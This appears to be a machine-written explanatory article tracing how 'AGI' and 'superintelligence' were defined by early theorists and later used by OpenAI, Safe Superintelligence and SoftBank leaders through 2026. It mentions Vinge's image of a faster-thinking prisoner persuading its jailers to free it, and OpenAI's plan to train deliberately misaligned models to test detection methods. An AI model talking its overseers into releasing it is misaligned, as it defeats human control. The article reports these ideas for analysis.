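# Artificial superintelligence and AGI in the statements of AI company founders

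## What AGI and superintelligence meant before AI companies adopted them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds people across nearly all of them. Neither term has an official definition. The founders and chief executives of the large AI companies use both terms for what they are building and often supply their own definitions. Several of them say that AGI is here or near and that superintelligence is the real goal, but they rarely explain what separates the two.

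The writers who developed the idea of superintelligence, from 1965 on, wanted to know what would happen once machines surpassed the most intelligent people. The researchers who spread the term AGI in the 2000s wanted a name for broad ability, to distinguish it from the single-purpose programs that most of their colleagues were building. Superintelligence refers to the level of a machine's ability and AGI mainly to its range, and the people who coined the terms did not design them as successive steps on one scale.

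### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of superintelligence is older than that of AGI, though it began under another name. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". To meet this definition, a machine must far outperform even the best person at every intellectual activity.

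Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out the intermediate steps of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). In his reconstruction, a machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. Because people designed the first such machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. If each machine does what it is capable of doing, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

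The argument holds only if there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's word for anything that might stop intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to build others. Examples are a disaster such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent it. Even without defeaters, each system could be more intelligent than the last while the whole series stayed below a fixed limit. Chalmers makes the step from "more intelligent each time" to "far more intelligent than people" a separate premise.

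Good's reasoning starts with a machine above the human level and goes up from there, with no stage at which a machine only matches a person. He also supported building such a machine, and opened his paper with the claim that human survival depends on its early construction.

### Superhumanity and superintelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took a grimmer view of the same argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium (Vinge, 1993). He quoted Good's claim that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, including a condition that Chalmers leaves out, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge doubted that it would be docile, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or robins. He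 used "singularity" to mean the point at which such machines drive progress and older ways of predicting the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge mentioned parity with humans only in passing. He noted that most of the controversy about AI concerned whether people could build a machine equivalent to a person. He had little doubt that if they could, they could build more intelligent beings shortly afterwards.

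Vinge spent more effort distinguishing two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a humanlike mind that runs much faster. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely talk the jailers into opening the door. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, which speed alone does not produce. A dog's mind running at very high speed would probably never arrive at a human insight, even after a thousand years of living as a dog. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence was only about the weak kind.

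Later writers most often quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all fields, and he counted wisdom, social skills and creativity in science among them. He left open whether it would run on a computer, a network or living tissue, and whether it would be conscious. Like Good, he compared the machine with the best people. He also required broad ability, so a system that outperformed every mathematician but had poor judgement and could not handle people would not qualify.

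Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single brain. His example was that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* Bostrom divided the idea into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, sets them out as follows:

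- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is strongest on work that splits into parallel parts, and it improves when somebody adds members or organises them better.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

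The reading-group guide gives an example of why the first two forms differ. Someone who thinks and works ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. For Bostrom, the forms differ in what they can do directly, but their indirect reach is the same because any of them could build the others in the long run.

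This breakdown makes "superintelligence" a looser term than the 1998 definition suggests. A million well-coordinated copies of a competent engineer might count as a collective superintelligence, even though no single copy is cleverer than a good human engineer. Chalmers is stricter. He stipulates that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence, so on his terms Vinge's fast prisoner has not become more intelligent.

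### The origin of AGI

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appears in the paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, worried that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off arms races too fast for anyone to control, and he needed a term for AI that could run factories and armies without people. He used the phrase for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and are usable in nearly any industrial or military role that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

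Gubrud's phrase "rival or surpass" covers both parity and superiority because he doubted that machines would stop at parity. He argued that a computer able to reason through a problem as a person does would do so without tiring or losing concentration, and with direct access to databases and fast calculation. Its owners could also copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of education. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote. He expected real systems to develop unevenly and in unfamiliar forms, "bypassing human equivalence". If he was right, nobody will ever observe a machine at exactly the human level, and a definition of AGI as parity describes a theoretical level of ability more than a kind of machine.

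Few people noticed Gubrud's phrase. It came into use after it was coined again independently around 2002, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book. Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* describes the book's subject as powerful AI "with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond". The working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he thought it too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel felt that the name lacked pizazz but had nothing better. He later learned that Gubrud had already used the term.

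Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in *Artificial general intelligence* (2007) that work explicitly aimed at engineering general intelligence in the short term had never had a name. Goertzel helped organise a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and a conference in Memphis in 2008, which became an annual series. He came away from the workshop convinced that many AI researchers already had this ambition but kept quiet about it for fear of damaging their reputations. So the new name also served to rally supporters, and Goertzel acknowledges that one of his main goals was to attract money and collaborators to his own projects.

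### Narrow and general ability

Goertzel wanted to distinguish AGI from narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. Goertzel used it to explain why he had not adopted "strong AI", the label that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred. That label implies that narrow AI is weak, but Deep Blue was a strong chess player. "Strong AI" also already had a separate meaning in philosophy, to do with whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

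ChatGPT is an example of general ability. The same system can draft a letter and then find the error in a computer program without being rebuilt. When OpenAI released it in 2022, it could attempt almost any task involving text but outperformed experts at very little. Deep Blue, by contrast, beat the world chess champion but could only play chess. Because a system can be general without being superhuman, and vice versa, a claim that a system is "superhuman" is hard to interpret unless the speaker says how many tasks it applies to.

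Goertzel conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will handle some kinds of problem better than others. The term "AGI" has not become more exact with use. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can perform, the variety of data it can handle, and success on tasks absent from its training. They argue that the term's popularity gives a false impression that its users share a goal.

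### Chalmers's ladder

An explicit separation of the two levels came from Chalmers, in the same 2010 paper, with labels of his own:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is far beyond the human level: say, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

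Chalmers connected AI, AI+ and AI++ with three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after that. Each premise holds only if there are no defeaters. "Before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" meant within decades, which Chalmers considered cautious. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it somewhat more likely than not before 2100.

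The ladder lets a reader accept one premise and reject the next. A sceptic might grant that machines will match people and then surpass them, but doubt that they will ever be as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Good and Vinge had not separated these claims.

The levels are unevenly spaced because they use different comparison groups. The lowest, AI, is measured against an average person, and the next against the most intelligent person alive. Anything in between, including a machine as capable as a good surgeon or a leading physicist, still counts as AI. The scheme also requires a single measure of intelligence on which any two systems can be compared, which Chalmers acknowledges is a simplifying assumption. A machine that beats every human at some tasks but loses to a child at others has no obvious place on such a scale.

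### From a research term to a company's mission

The term AGI reached the companies through the same small group of people. Legg co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. A profile of Hassabis on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' website describes him hesitating on stage at a San Francisco conference that August before saying "AGI". The profile defines AGI as a program that performs intellectual tasks "as well as, or better than, a human". Like Gubrud's definition, this covers both matching and surpassing humans. Google DeepMind researchers have since published graded definitions of AGI.

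OpenAI, founded in 2015 by Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others, wrote AGI into its mission in April 2018. By then it already had a superhuman narrow system. Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director and later a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, told Congress that month that the company's AI could out-compete human champions at the video game Dota 2. The mission concerned much broader systems, and OpenAI's Charter, which set out its principles for pursuing that mission, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

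OpenAI's definition bases the range of abilities a system needs on the labour market. Bostrom required wisdom and social skills, but this definition requires them only where somebody pays for them, and the word "most" allows a system to do some jobs badly. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that OpenAI reduces complex scientific and social questions to economic ones. But the definition is closer to something an outsider could check than a comparison of minds is, although OpenAI did not say who would check.

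The Charter's definition requires a system to "outperform" humans, so a machine exactly as good as the people who now do a job would not meet it. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines with real intelligence* (2018) described the Charter as a plan to make machines smarter than people, and a later company page, OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, has the similar wording "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI did not specify in the Charter how large the lead must be, or whether "humans" means typical workers or the best in each trade. If it means the best, a system that met the definition would surpass the leading experts in most paid occupations, which is well above Chalmers's first rung and not obviously below his second. The Charter has no threshold above this definition and does not use the word "superintelligence".

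## How OpenAI moved its stated aim from AGI to superintelligence

OpenAI's 2018 Charter set one goal, AGI, and named nothing beyond it. In 2025 Sam Altman, the company's co-founder and chief executive, called OpenAI a superintelligence research company. Texts that he and his colleagues published between 2023 and 2026 show an uneven shift from one aim to the other. In 2026 OpenAI again used the term AGI, for something it wants everyone to have, and its mission statement still names AGI.

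### Superintelligence as a safety problem

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new research team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the announcement and led the team. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, and the two leaders hoped to solve the core technical problems in that time.

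The announcement contains the word "superintelligence" eleven times and "superintelligent" twice. "AGI" occurs once, in a footnote where Sutskever and Leike explained that they focused on superintelligence "to stress a much higher capability level". They chose the harder target because they were very unsure how fast the technology would develop over the next few years.

The choice to aim for superintelligence rather than AGI mattered technically. Developers at the time aligned their models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. Sutskever and Leike argued that people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so the method would fail somewhere above the human level. Improved versions of the method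 might have been enough for a team that aimed only at AGI.

Their plan nevertheless ran through the human level. They wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work on more capable systems. They expected to need three things first:

- a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge, with AI systems helping to evaluate other AI systems
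- automated searches for bad behaviour in the resulting model, and for signs of trouble in its internal workings
- a test of the whole process, in which the team would train misaligned models on purpose and check that its methods caught them

OpenAI had sketched the same idea a few months earlier in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which proposed using AI to help people evaluate complex models and, later, to help invent new alignment techniques. In the July version, people would use a roughly human-level system to deal with a more capable one. Sutskever and Leike did not call the human-level system AGI, but they already placed it before the more capable system.

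They wrote that superintelligence could help solve many of the world's most important problems but could also lead to human extinction. They devoted the announcement to keeping it under control and did not present building it as OpenAI's aim. OpenAI had used the word similarly that May in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, in May 2024, after Sutskever, Leike and other safety researchers left the company, according to the online explainer *What is superalignment?*.

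### AGI becomes a smaller event

Altman played down AGI before he announced a new aim. On 4 December 2024, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him on stage at the DealBook Summit, an annual New York Times event. The newspaper's page for the recording, *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024), describes AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and would "matter much less", as Alex Heath reported in The Verge. He said the world would go on mostly as before, with faster growth, followed by "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence".

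Altman also said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had raised "don't come at the AGI moment". This was a change from *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which OpenAI had warned that AGI itself would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks* compared the two statements.

The difference may have arisen because Altman came to think that a machine of a given ability would disturb the world less than he once expected, or because he began to use "AGI" for a less capable machine. Heath took the second view, under the headline *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. Altman's remark alone doesn't settle the matter, because he spoke only of "what we call AGI" and didn't specify a level of ability. "Long" could also refer to either years or the distance in ability. If he meant years, he differed from Good, who expected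 machines that design better machines to leave people behind in an "intelligence explosion".

### The aim moves beyond AGI

A month later, on 5 January 2025, Altman published *Reflections*, an essay on his personal blog marking ChatGPT's second birthday. Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to turn its aim "beyond that, to superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

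Altman qualified both terms but explained neither qualifier. TIME connected the traditional understanding of AGI with the definition in OpenAI's Charter, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. VentureBeat (2025) used OpenAI's other wording, systems "generally smarter than humans". That already sounds like a mild form of superintelligence, which may be why Altman added "in the true sense of the word" to indicate something more advanced.

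Altman used "AGI" four times in the essay, in describing the belief on which he and others founded OpenAI, the company's mission, a goal that was getting closer, and what he said OpenAI now knew how to build. He used "superintelligence" twice and "superintelligent" once, all in one paragraph near the end about what comes next. He predicted that superintelligent tools could speed up scientific discovery "well beyond what we are capable of doing on our own" and so make the world much richer.

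Altman changed OpenAI's aim to superintelligence without claiming to have built AGI, on the grounds that the company knew how to build it. He also used the word "superintelligence" differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Shifts Attention to Superintelligence in 2025* pointed out that the company had used it for several years when discussing the risks of AI. In *Reflections*, Altman presents superintelligence as the "glorious future" that OpenAI's staff are there for, and mentions the danger only in a remark about the need to act with great care.

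Altman (2025) went further in June 2025, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that OpenAI was many things by now, but "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". The essay uses "superintelligence" five times and "AGI" once, in brackets. To show how far the field had already come, Altman asked readers to think back to 2020 and imagine how it would have sounded to have "something close to AGI by 2025".

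In the essay, Altman also repeats his point from the DealBook interview that AGI is not much of a moment. He described progress as "one smooth curve" on which each wonder soon becomes routine. On such a curve, AGI and superintelligence are stretches of the same line, and people might not notice passing from one to the other. This is hard to reconcile with his opening, where he announced that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started, because those images come from the older argument that there is a sharp break.

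Altman made the boundary vaguer still by writing that ChatGPT was "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who has ever lived. His reason was that hundreds of millions of people relied on it every day. Wide use would not make ChatGPT superintelligent under Bostrom's definition, which concerns how well an intellect performs.

His plan was first to solve the alignment problem, as the disbanded team had set out to do, and then to make superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated" in any person, company or country. He added that the industry was building "a brain for the world" that would be extremely personalised and easy to use. So by mid-2025 OpenAI aimed to distribute superintelligence as well as develop it.

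OpenAI also kept using the term "AGI". In December 2025, it marked its tenth anniversary with a post by Altman, *Ten years* (2025), whose subtitle refers to "the path toward AGI that benefits all of humanity".

### A definition for policymakers

OpenAI next used "superintelligence" to address governments. On 6 April 2026 it released *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which Goldman (2026) described in Fortune as a 13-page paper meant to start a conversation. Its twenty proposals include a national investment fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, pilots of a 32-hour working week at full pay, and plans for containing dangerous AI systems that nobody can easily recall. OpenAI's policy staff and researchers developed the proposals together, according to the company's newsletter, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*.

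The paper opens by defining superintelligence as AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI", a definition the website Patheos reprinted in *OpenAI's Proposed "Industrial Policy"*. In 2023 OpenAI had defined superintelligence by its distance from AGI. Here it defined superintelligence by comparison with people and left AGI out of the definition.

Goldman's summary of the definition stops at "the smartest humans", but the rest of the sentence makes the test harder by comparing the machine with humans who have AI assistance. A machine that proves theorems better than any mathematician working alone would pass Goldman's version. It would fail OpenAI's if a leading mathematician with a good AI assistant still did better. The standard also rises over time, because people get better results as their assistants improve.

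The definition doesn't specify which AI the people may use. If they may use the machine being tested, they can at least copy its answers, so it will beat them only where their own contributions make the result worse or slower. A machine would then count as superintelligent only when even the best people have nothing to add. If they may use only a weaker assistant, the standard is easier to meet, and how much easier depends on how weak the assistant is.

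The same opening passage describes progress so far as a move from fast, narrow tasks to general tasks that used to take people hours. It then says, "Now, we're beginning a transition toward superintelligence," without mentioning a stage called AGI in between. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes at length passages in which OpenAI compared this transition to the arrival of the Industrial Age, after which the Progressive Era and the New Deal brought in labour protections and social safety nets. A transition of that kind takes decades and can begin before anyone has built a superintelligent machine.

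OpenAI used the word "superintelligence" inconsistently even when promoting the paper. Its introductory web page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), begins "As we move toward superintelligence" and does not contain "AGI". The newsletter issue on the same proposals contains neither term and refers to "a new phase of economic and social organization". On the day of the release, OpenAI held a public discussion, *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), where the moderator asked Altman why the company was talking so much about superintelligence now. Altman answered that progress was still accelerating and that "we believe we are very close now". He then spoke of "powerful models" and "extremely capable models", without repeating "superintelligence".

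### Personal AGI

Two months later, OpenAI reversed its choice of terms. On 8 June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a company plan that uses "AGI" six times and never uses "superintelligence" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). The plan has appeared under two titles, *Built to benefit everyone* and *Built for broad benefit*.

Altman and Pachocki listed three goals for OpenAI: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up the economy while trying to ensure that the gains are widely shared, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They also divided the company's history into three phases. OpenAI first did research toward AGI, then became a product company while continuing to make progress toward AGI. In the third phase, now beginning, its main task is to make advanced AI abundant, affordable, safe and easy enough for everyone to use.

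Two of the six uses of "AGI" are in statements of the mission, and two describe the research of the earlier phases. Another is in the phrase "post-AGI world", where AGI separates one period from the next. The last is "a personal AGI", where the indefinite article makes AGI something a person can own, like a phone.

Altman and Pachocki did not define a personal AGI. NDTV's report on the plan defined AGI as AI that can perform most of the cognitive tasks that humans can. If a personal AGI has to meet the stricter definition in the Charter, each owner would have a system that outperforms people at most paid work, very likely including the owner's job. The plan's examples are more modest: AI that helps someone understand a medical bill, learn a skill or start a small business. Altman and Pachocki also wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". A much improved ChatGPT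 would fit those examples, in which case "AGI" would mean little more than a good assistant. The plan does not rule out either reading.

In June 2025 Altman already wanted to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and highly personalised. In June 2026 he and Pachocki wanted to give everyone a personal AGI. The promise of wide access stayed the same, but the technology was now called AGI, the less ambitious of the two terms. OpenAI's *Our principles* gives a third version of the goal, which is to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible".

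The goal of an automated AI researcher goes back even further, to 2023, when Sutskever and Leike proposed building a roughly human-level one to work on alignment. In November 2025, in *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI judged its current systems to be "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". Under the 2026 plan, AI systems would do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its staff. Altman and Pachocki gave much the same reason as the 2023 team, that people will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. This goal has changed less than the terms OpenAI has used alongside it. It is also easier to check than AGI or superintelligence, since OpenAI can observe how much of its research its models do.

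The plan does not mention superintelligence, but Fortune (2026) reported in July that Altman welcomed the development of superintelligent AI and expected it to be "hugely positive".

### Two warnings with different words

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's leaders published two texts about the danger of AI that outgrows human control, but made opposite word choices in them.

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, Pachocki (2026) used "AGI" twice and never used "superintelligence". He wrote that OpenAI sought so much computing power from about 2017 in order to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. He also repeated the June plan's goal of a personal AGI, in a list that began with the automated researcher, which he considered by far the most urgent item. Elsewhere he wrote of "machine intelligence", "incredibly intelligent machines" and "an alien intellect exceeding our own".

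These phrases plainly describe what other people call superintelligence. Pachocki's argument may explain why he didn't use the word. He holds that the intelligence produced by current methods is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". A system can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, because it only has to surpass enough of them. As it surpasses people in more areas, its overall capability also becomes harder to judge.

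On this view, neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence" fits well. AI may never be on par with people across all tasks, and a system could pose most of the dangers of superintelligence while doing worse than people at some things. Gubrud had predicted such uneven development in 1997. Pachocki's practical worry is about systems that help build their successors, and he could state it without naming a level of ability.

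The second text is OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026, in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. It uses "superintelligence" seven times and does not mention "AGI". The statement calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", so "superintelligence" has a slightly different sense here and covers a range of levels above the human one. A company could in principle enter that range and go no further.

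The statement also puts a condition on the aim Altman announced in 2025. OpenAI, which had described itself as a superintelligence research company before anything else, now says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future. It still considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

### AGI as a stage, a product and a mission

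The table gives the number of times each word occurs in these texts. The column for superintelligence includes "superintelligent".

| Date | Text | AGI | Superintelligence | Main use of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | *Introducing Superalignment* | 1 | 13 | Superintelligence is a safety problem |
| January 2025 | *Reflections* | 4 | 3 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI; superintelligence is the next aim |
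| June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | 1 | 5 | AGI measures past progress; superintelligence is the aim |
| April 2026 | Web page introducing the industrial policy paper | 0 | 1 | Society is moving toward superintelligence |
| June 2026 | *Built to benefit everyone* | 6 | 0 | AGI is the mission, a stage and a product |
| September 2026 | *An Alien Mind* | 2 | 0 | AGI is a past concern and a product |
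| November 2026 | Statement on limits | 0 | 7 | Superintelligence is a range that needs limits |

The texts differ in length, so the zeros matter more than the sizes of the other counts. From 2025 on, OpenAI's leaders tended to write "superintelligence" when they described their research ambitions or asked governments and rival companies to act, and "AGI" when they described the mission or what customers would get. *An Alien Mind* is an exception, because Pachocki called for international coordination in it without using the word "superintelligence". OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to have a fixed rule for which word to use, and someone judging its intentions by word counts alone would have wrongly concluded in June 2026 that it had given up on superintelligence.

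The meaning of "AGI" has changed more clearly than how often the term occurs. In 2018 AGI was the end point of OpenAI's plans. By the end of 2024 Altman described it as an early point on the way to superintelligence, and by June 2026 he and Pachocki were writing about the world after it. In the same plan they offered everyone on Earth an AGI of their own. A company can reach a stage or release a product and then move on, so AGI is a weaker commitment than it was as the final goal.

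Despite this shift, OpenAI's public policy agenda of 3 June 2026 still gives the mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity". OpenAI had no formal need to change this wording, because the Charter's definition of AGI sets a minimum level of ability and no maximum. Any superintelligence that reached the minimum would also count as AGI, so OpenAI could aim for any higher level of ability without amending its mission.

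## Founders who name superintelligence as their goal

OpenAI kept AGI in its mission while it turned towards superintelligence. Several other leaders have made superintelligence their stated goal, and since 2024 they have used the word in the names of companies and laboratories. They define it differently. Ilya Sutskever describes a machine that learns very fast, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank gives a numerical definition, and Eddie Wu of Alibaba describes a machine that improves itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft each add an adjective that changes the word's meaning.

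### Sutskever's fast learner

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence, a company named after its goal. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, as Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune.

The three founders of Safe Superintelligence described it in their founding statement as the world's first "straight-shot" laboratory, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". A straight shot means that the company sells nothing before it reaches that goal. The founders wanted to make their systems more capable as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and they thought that having no product cycles would let them do this without short-term commercial pressure. The statement opens by claiming that superintelligence is within reach, but it does not define superintelligence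 or mention AGI.

Sutskever explained what he had in mind in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that the terms "AGI" and "pre-training" had shaped everyone's thinking. Like Goertzel, he saw "AGI" mainly as a reaction to narrow AI, from people who wanted a system that could "just do all the things". Pre-training is the first stage in building a language model, when it learns from an enormous body of text. It improves a model at almost everything at once, so it looked like a direct way to build general AI.

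Sutskever argued that both ideas "overshot the target", because they led people to expect a finished system that can already do everything. By that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI". People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, which they make up for by learning throughout life.

He therefore imagined a successful superintelligence as "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know little at first. Its makers would send out copies to become programmers or doctors, and each would learn its job partly by trial and error. Patel suggested, and Sutskever agreed, that OpenAI's Charter describes a mind that can do every job, whereas Sutskever was proposing one that can learn to do every job.

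On its first day in a hospital, such a machine would be a worse doctor than the human doctors there. So it would fail the Charter's test for AGI, which concerns performance at work, even though Sutskever calls it superintelligent. Whether it would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence depends on whether "much smarter" refers to what a mind knows or to how quickly it can learn.

It is also unclear how much better than people the machine would have to be at learning. Sutskever agreed with Patel that current models were better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding but worse at learning. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt, and a machine that matched this ability would be a human-level learner. Patel suggested that it might then go further by becoming good enough at AI research to improve its own learning algorithm,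 or by having copies of itself learn many different jobs and pool the results, which people cannot do with their minds. When Patel asked whether wide use would bring an intelligence explosion, Sutskever said it would probably bring rapid economic growth.

Patel later asked when there would be a system that could learn as well as a person and, as a result, become superhuman. Sutskever guessed five to twenty years. Although he rejects the usual picture of AGI, he keeps something like the two steps, a human-level stage followed by a superhuman one. He defines the human-level stage by the ability to learn. He expected the methods then in use to keep improving for some time and then "peter out" before reaching that stage.

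By the time of the interview, Sutskever was less sure of the straight shot, and answered "Maybe" when asked whether it was still the plan. He said progress might take too long, and he had come to think people cannot imagine powerful AI until they see it working. Patel added that engineers made aeroplanes and the Linux operating system safer largely by putting them into use and fixing the failures. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the real question was what to release first.

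To make superintelligence safe, Sutskever proposed that the first superintelligent systems should care about sentient life. He thought this might be easier to achieve than care for humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, with humans a very small fraction, so the rule might not keep people in control. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion, but wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to use.

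Sutskever also said that a superintelligent AI could be "useful and narrow at the same time". He expected companies to specialise, with one very good at some complicated area of business and another at litigation. Patel pointed out that a machine able to learn any job would have no need to specialise. Sutskever replied that building up expertise would take so much computing power and experience that a competitor would not bother to repeat the work. In his account, each system is narrow because of what it has learned, while the underlying learner remains general.

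In July 2026 Safe Superintelligence announced a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). The deal gave the company about ten times the computing power and an investment that a source put at several billion dollars, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua (*Nvidia інвестує мільярди в стартап Іллі Суцкевера, який створює "безпечний" надрозумний ШІ*). Sutskever said that the company's research was now worth scaling up. He has disclosed little about that research except that it concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, according to a Russian-language report in The Insider (*Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*). A month after the announcement, the Israeli newspaper Globes suggested that a first product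 might be close (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026).

### Son's multiples

Masayoshi Son founded and runs SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that owns large stakes in technology businesses. Speaking about AGI in October 2023, he predicted that AI smarter than people would arrive within ten years, and gave a tenfold multiple for AI's intelligence by 2030 (Fortune, 2023).

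The following June, Son told shareholders that AGI would be one to ten times smarter than humans and artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be 10,000 times smarter, according to PYMNTS's *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son*. He thought AGI would not require people to restructure their lives, but ASI would be "a totally different story". He also told them, "I think I was born to realize ASI" (Fortune, 2024).

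Son is unusual in giving numbers for both AGI and superintelligence. He defines AGI as one to ten times as smart as people and superintelligence as 10,000 times as smart, with no name for anything in between. This wide gap helps explain why he expects AGI to change daily life little.

Son's multiples have no agreed unit. Saying that one thing is 10,000 times another requires a scale with a true zero, like those for weight and length, and intelligence tests do not provide one. An IQ score places someone relative to an average of 100, so a person who scores 150 does not have one and a half times the intelligence of a person who scores 100.

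The 10,000-fold multiple would make sense as a measure of speed. A machine 10,000 times faster than a person would do in one hour what takes a person 10,000 working hours, or about five years. Bostrom calls this speed superintelligence, and Vinge would have called it weak superhumanity. Son's description is closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Quartz reported him saying that ASI models would work together like the neurons in a brain and reach the 10,000-fold level by interacting. The individual models are apparently already ASI before they reach that level, so the threshold for a single model is unclear.

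The reports also use different comparison groups. Fortune describes ASI as 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person, while PYMNTS describes it as 10,000 times smarter than humans. The difference may hardly matter with a multiple this large, but it matters more for AGI, because a machine at the bottom of Son's range would equal either a genius or a typical person, depending on the group.

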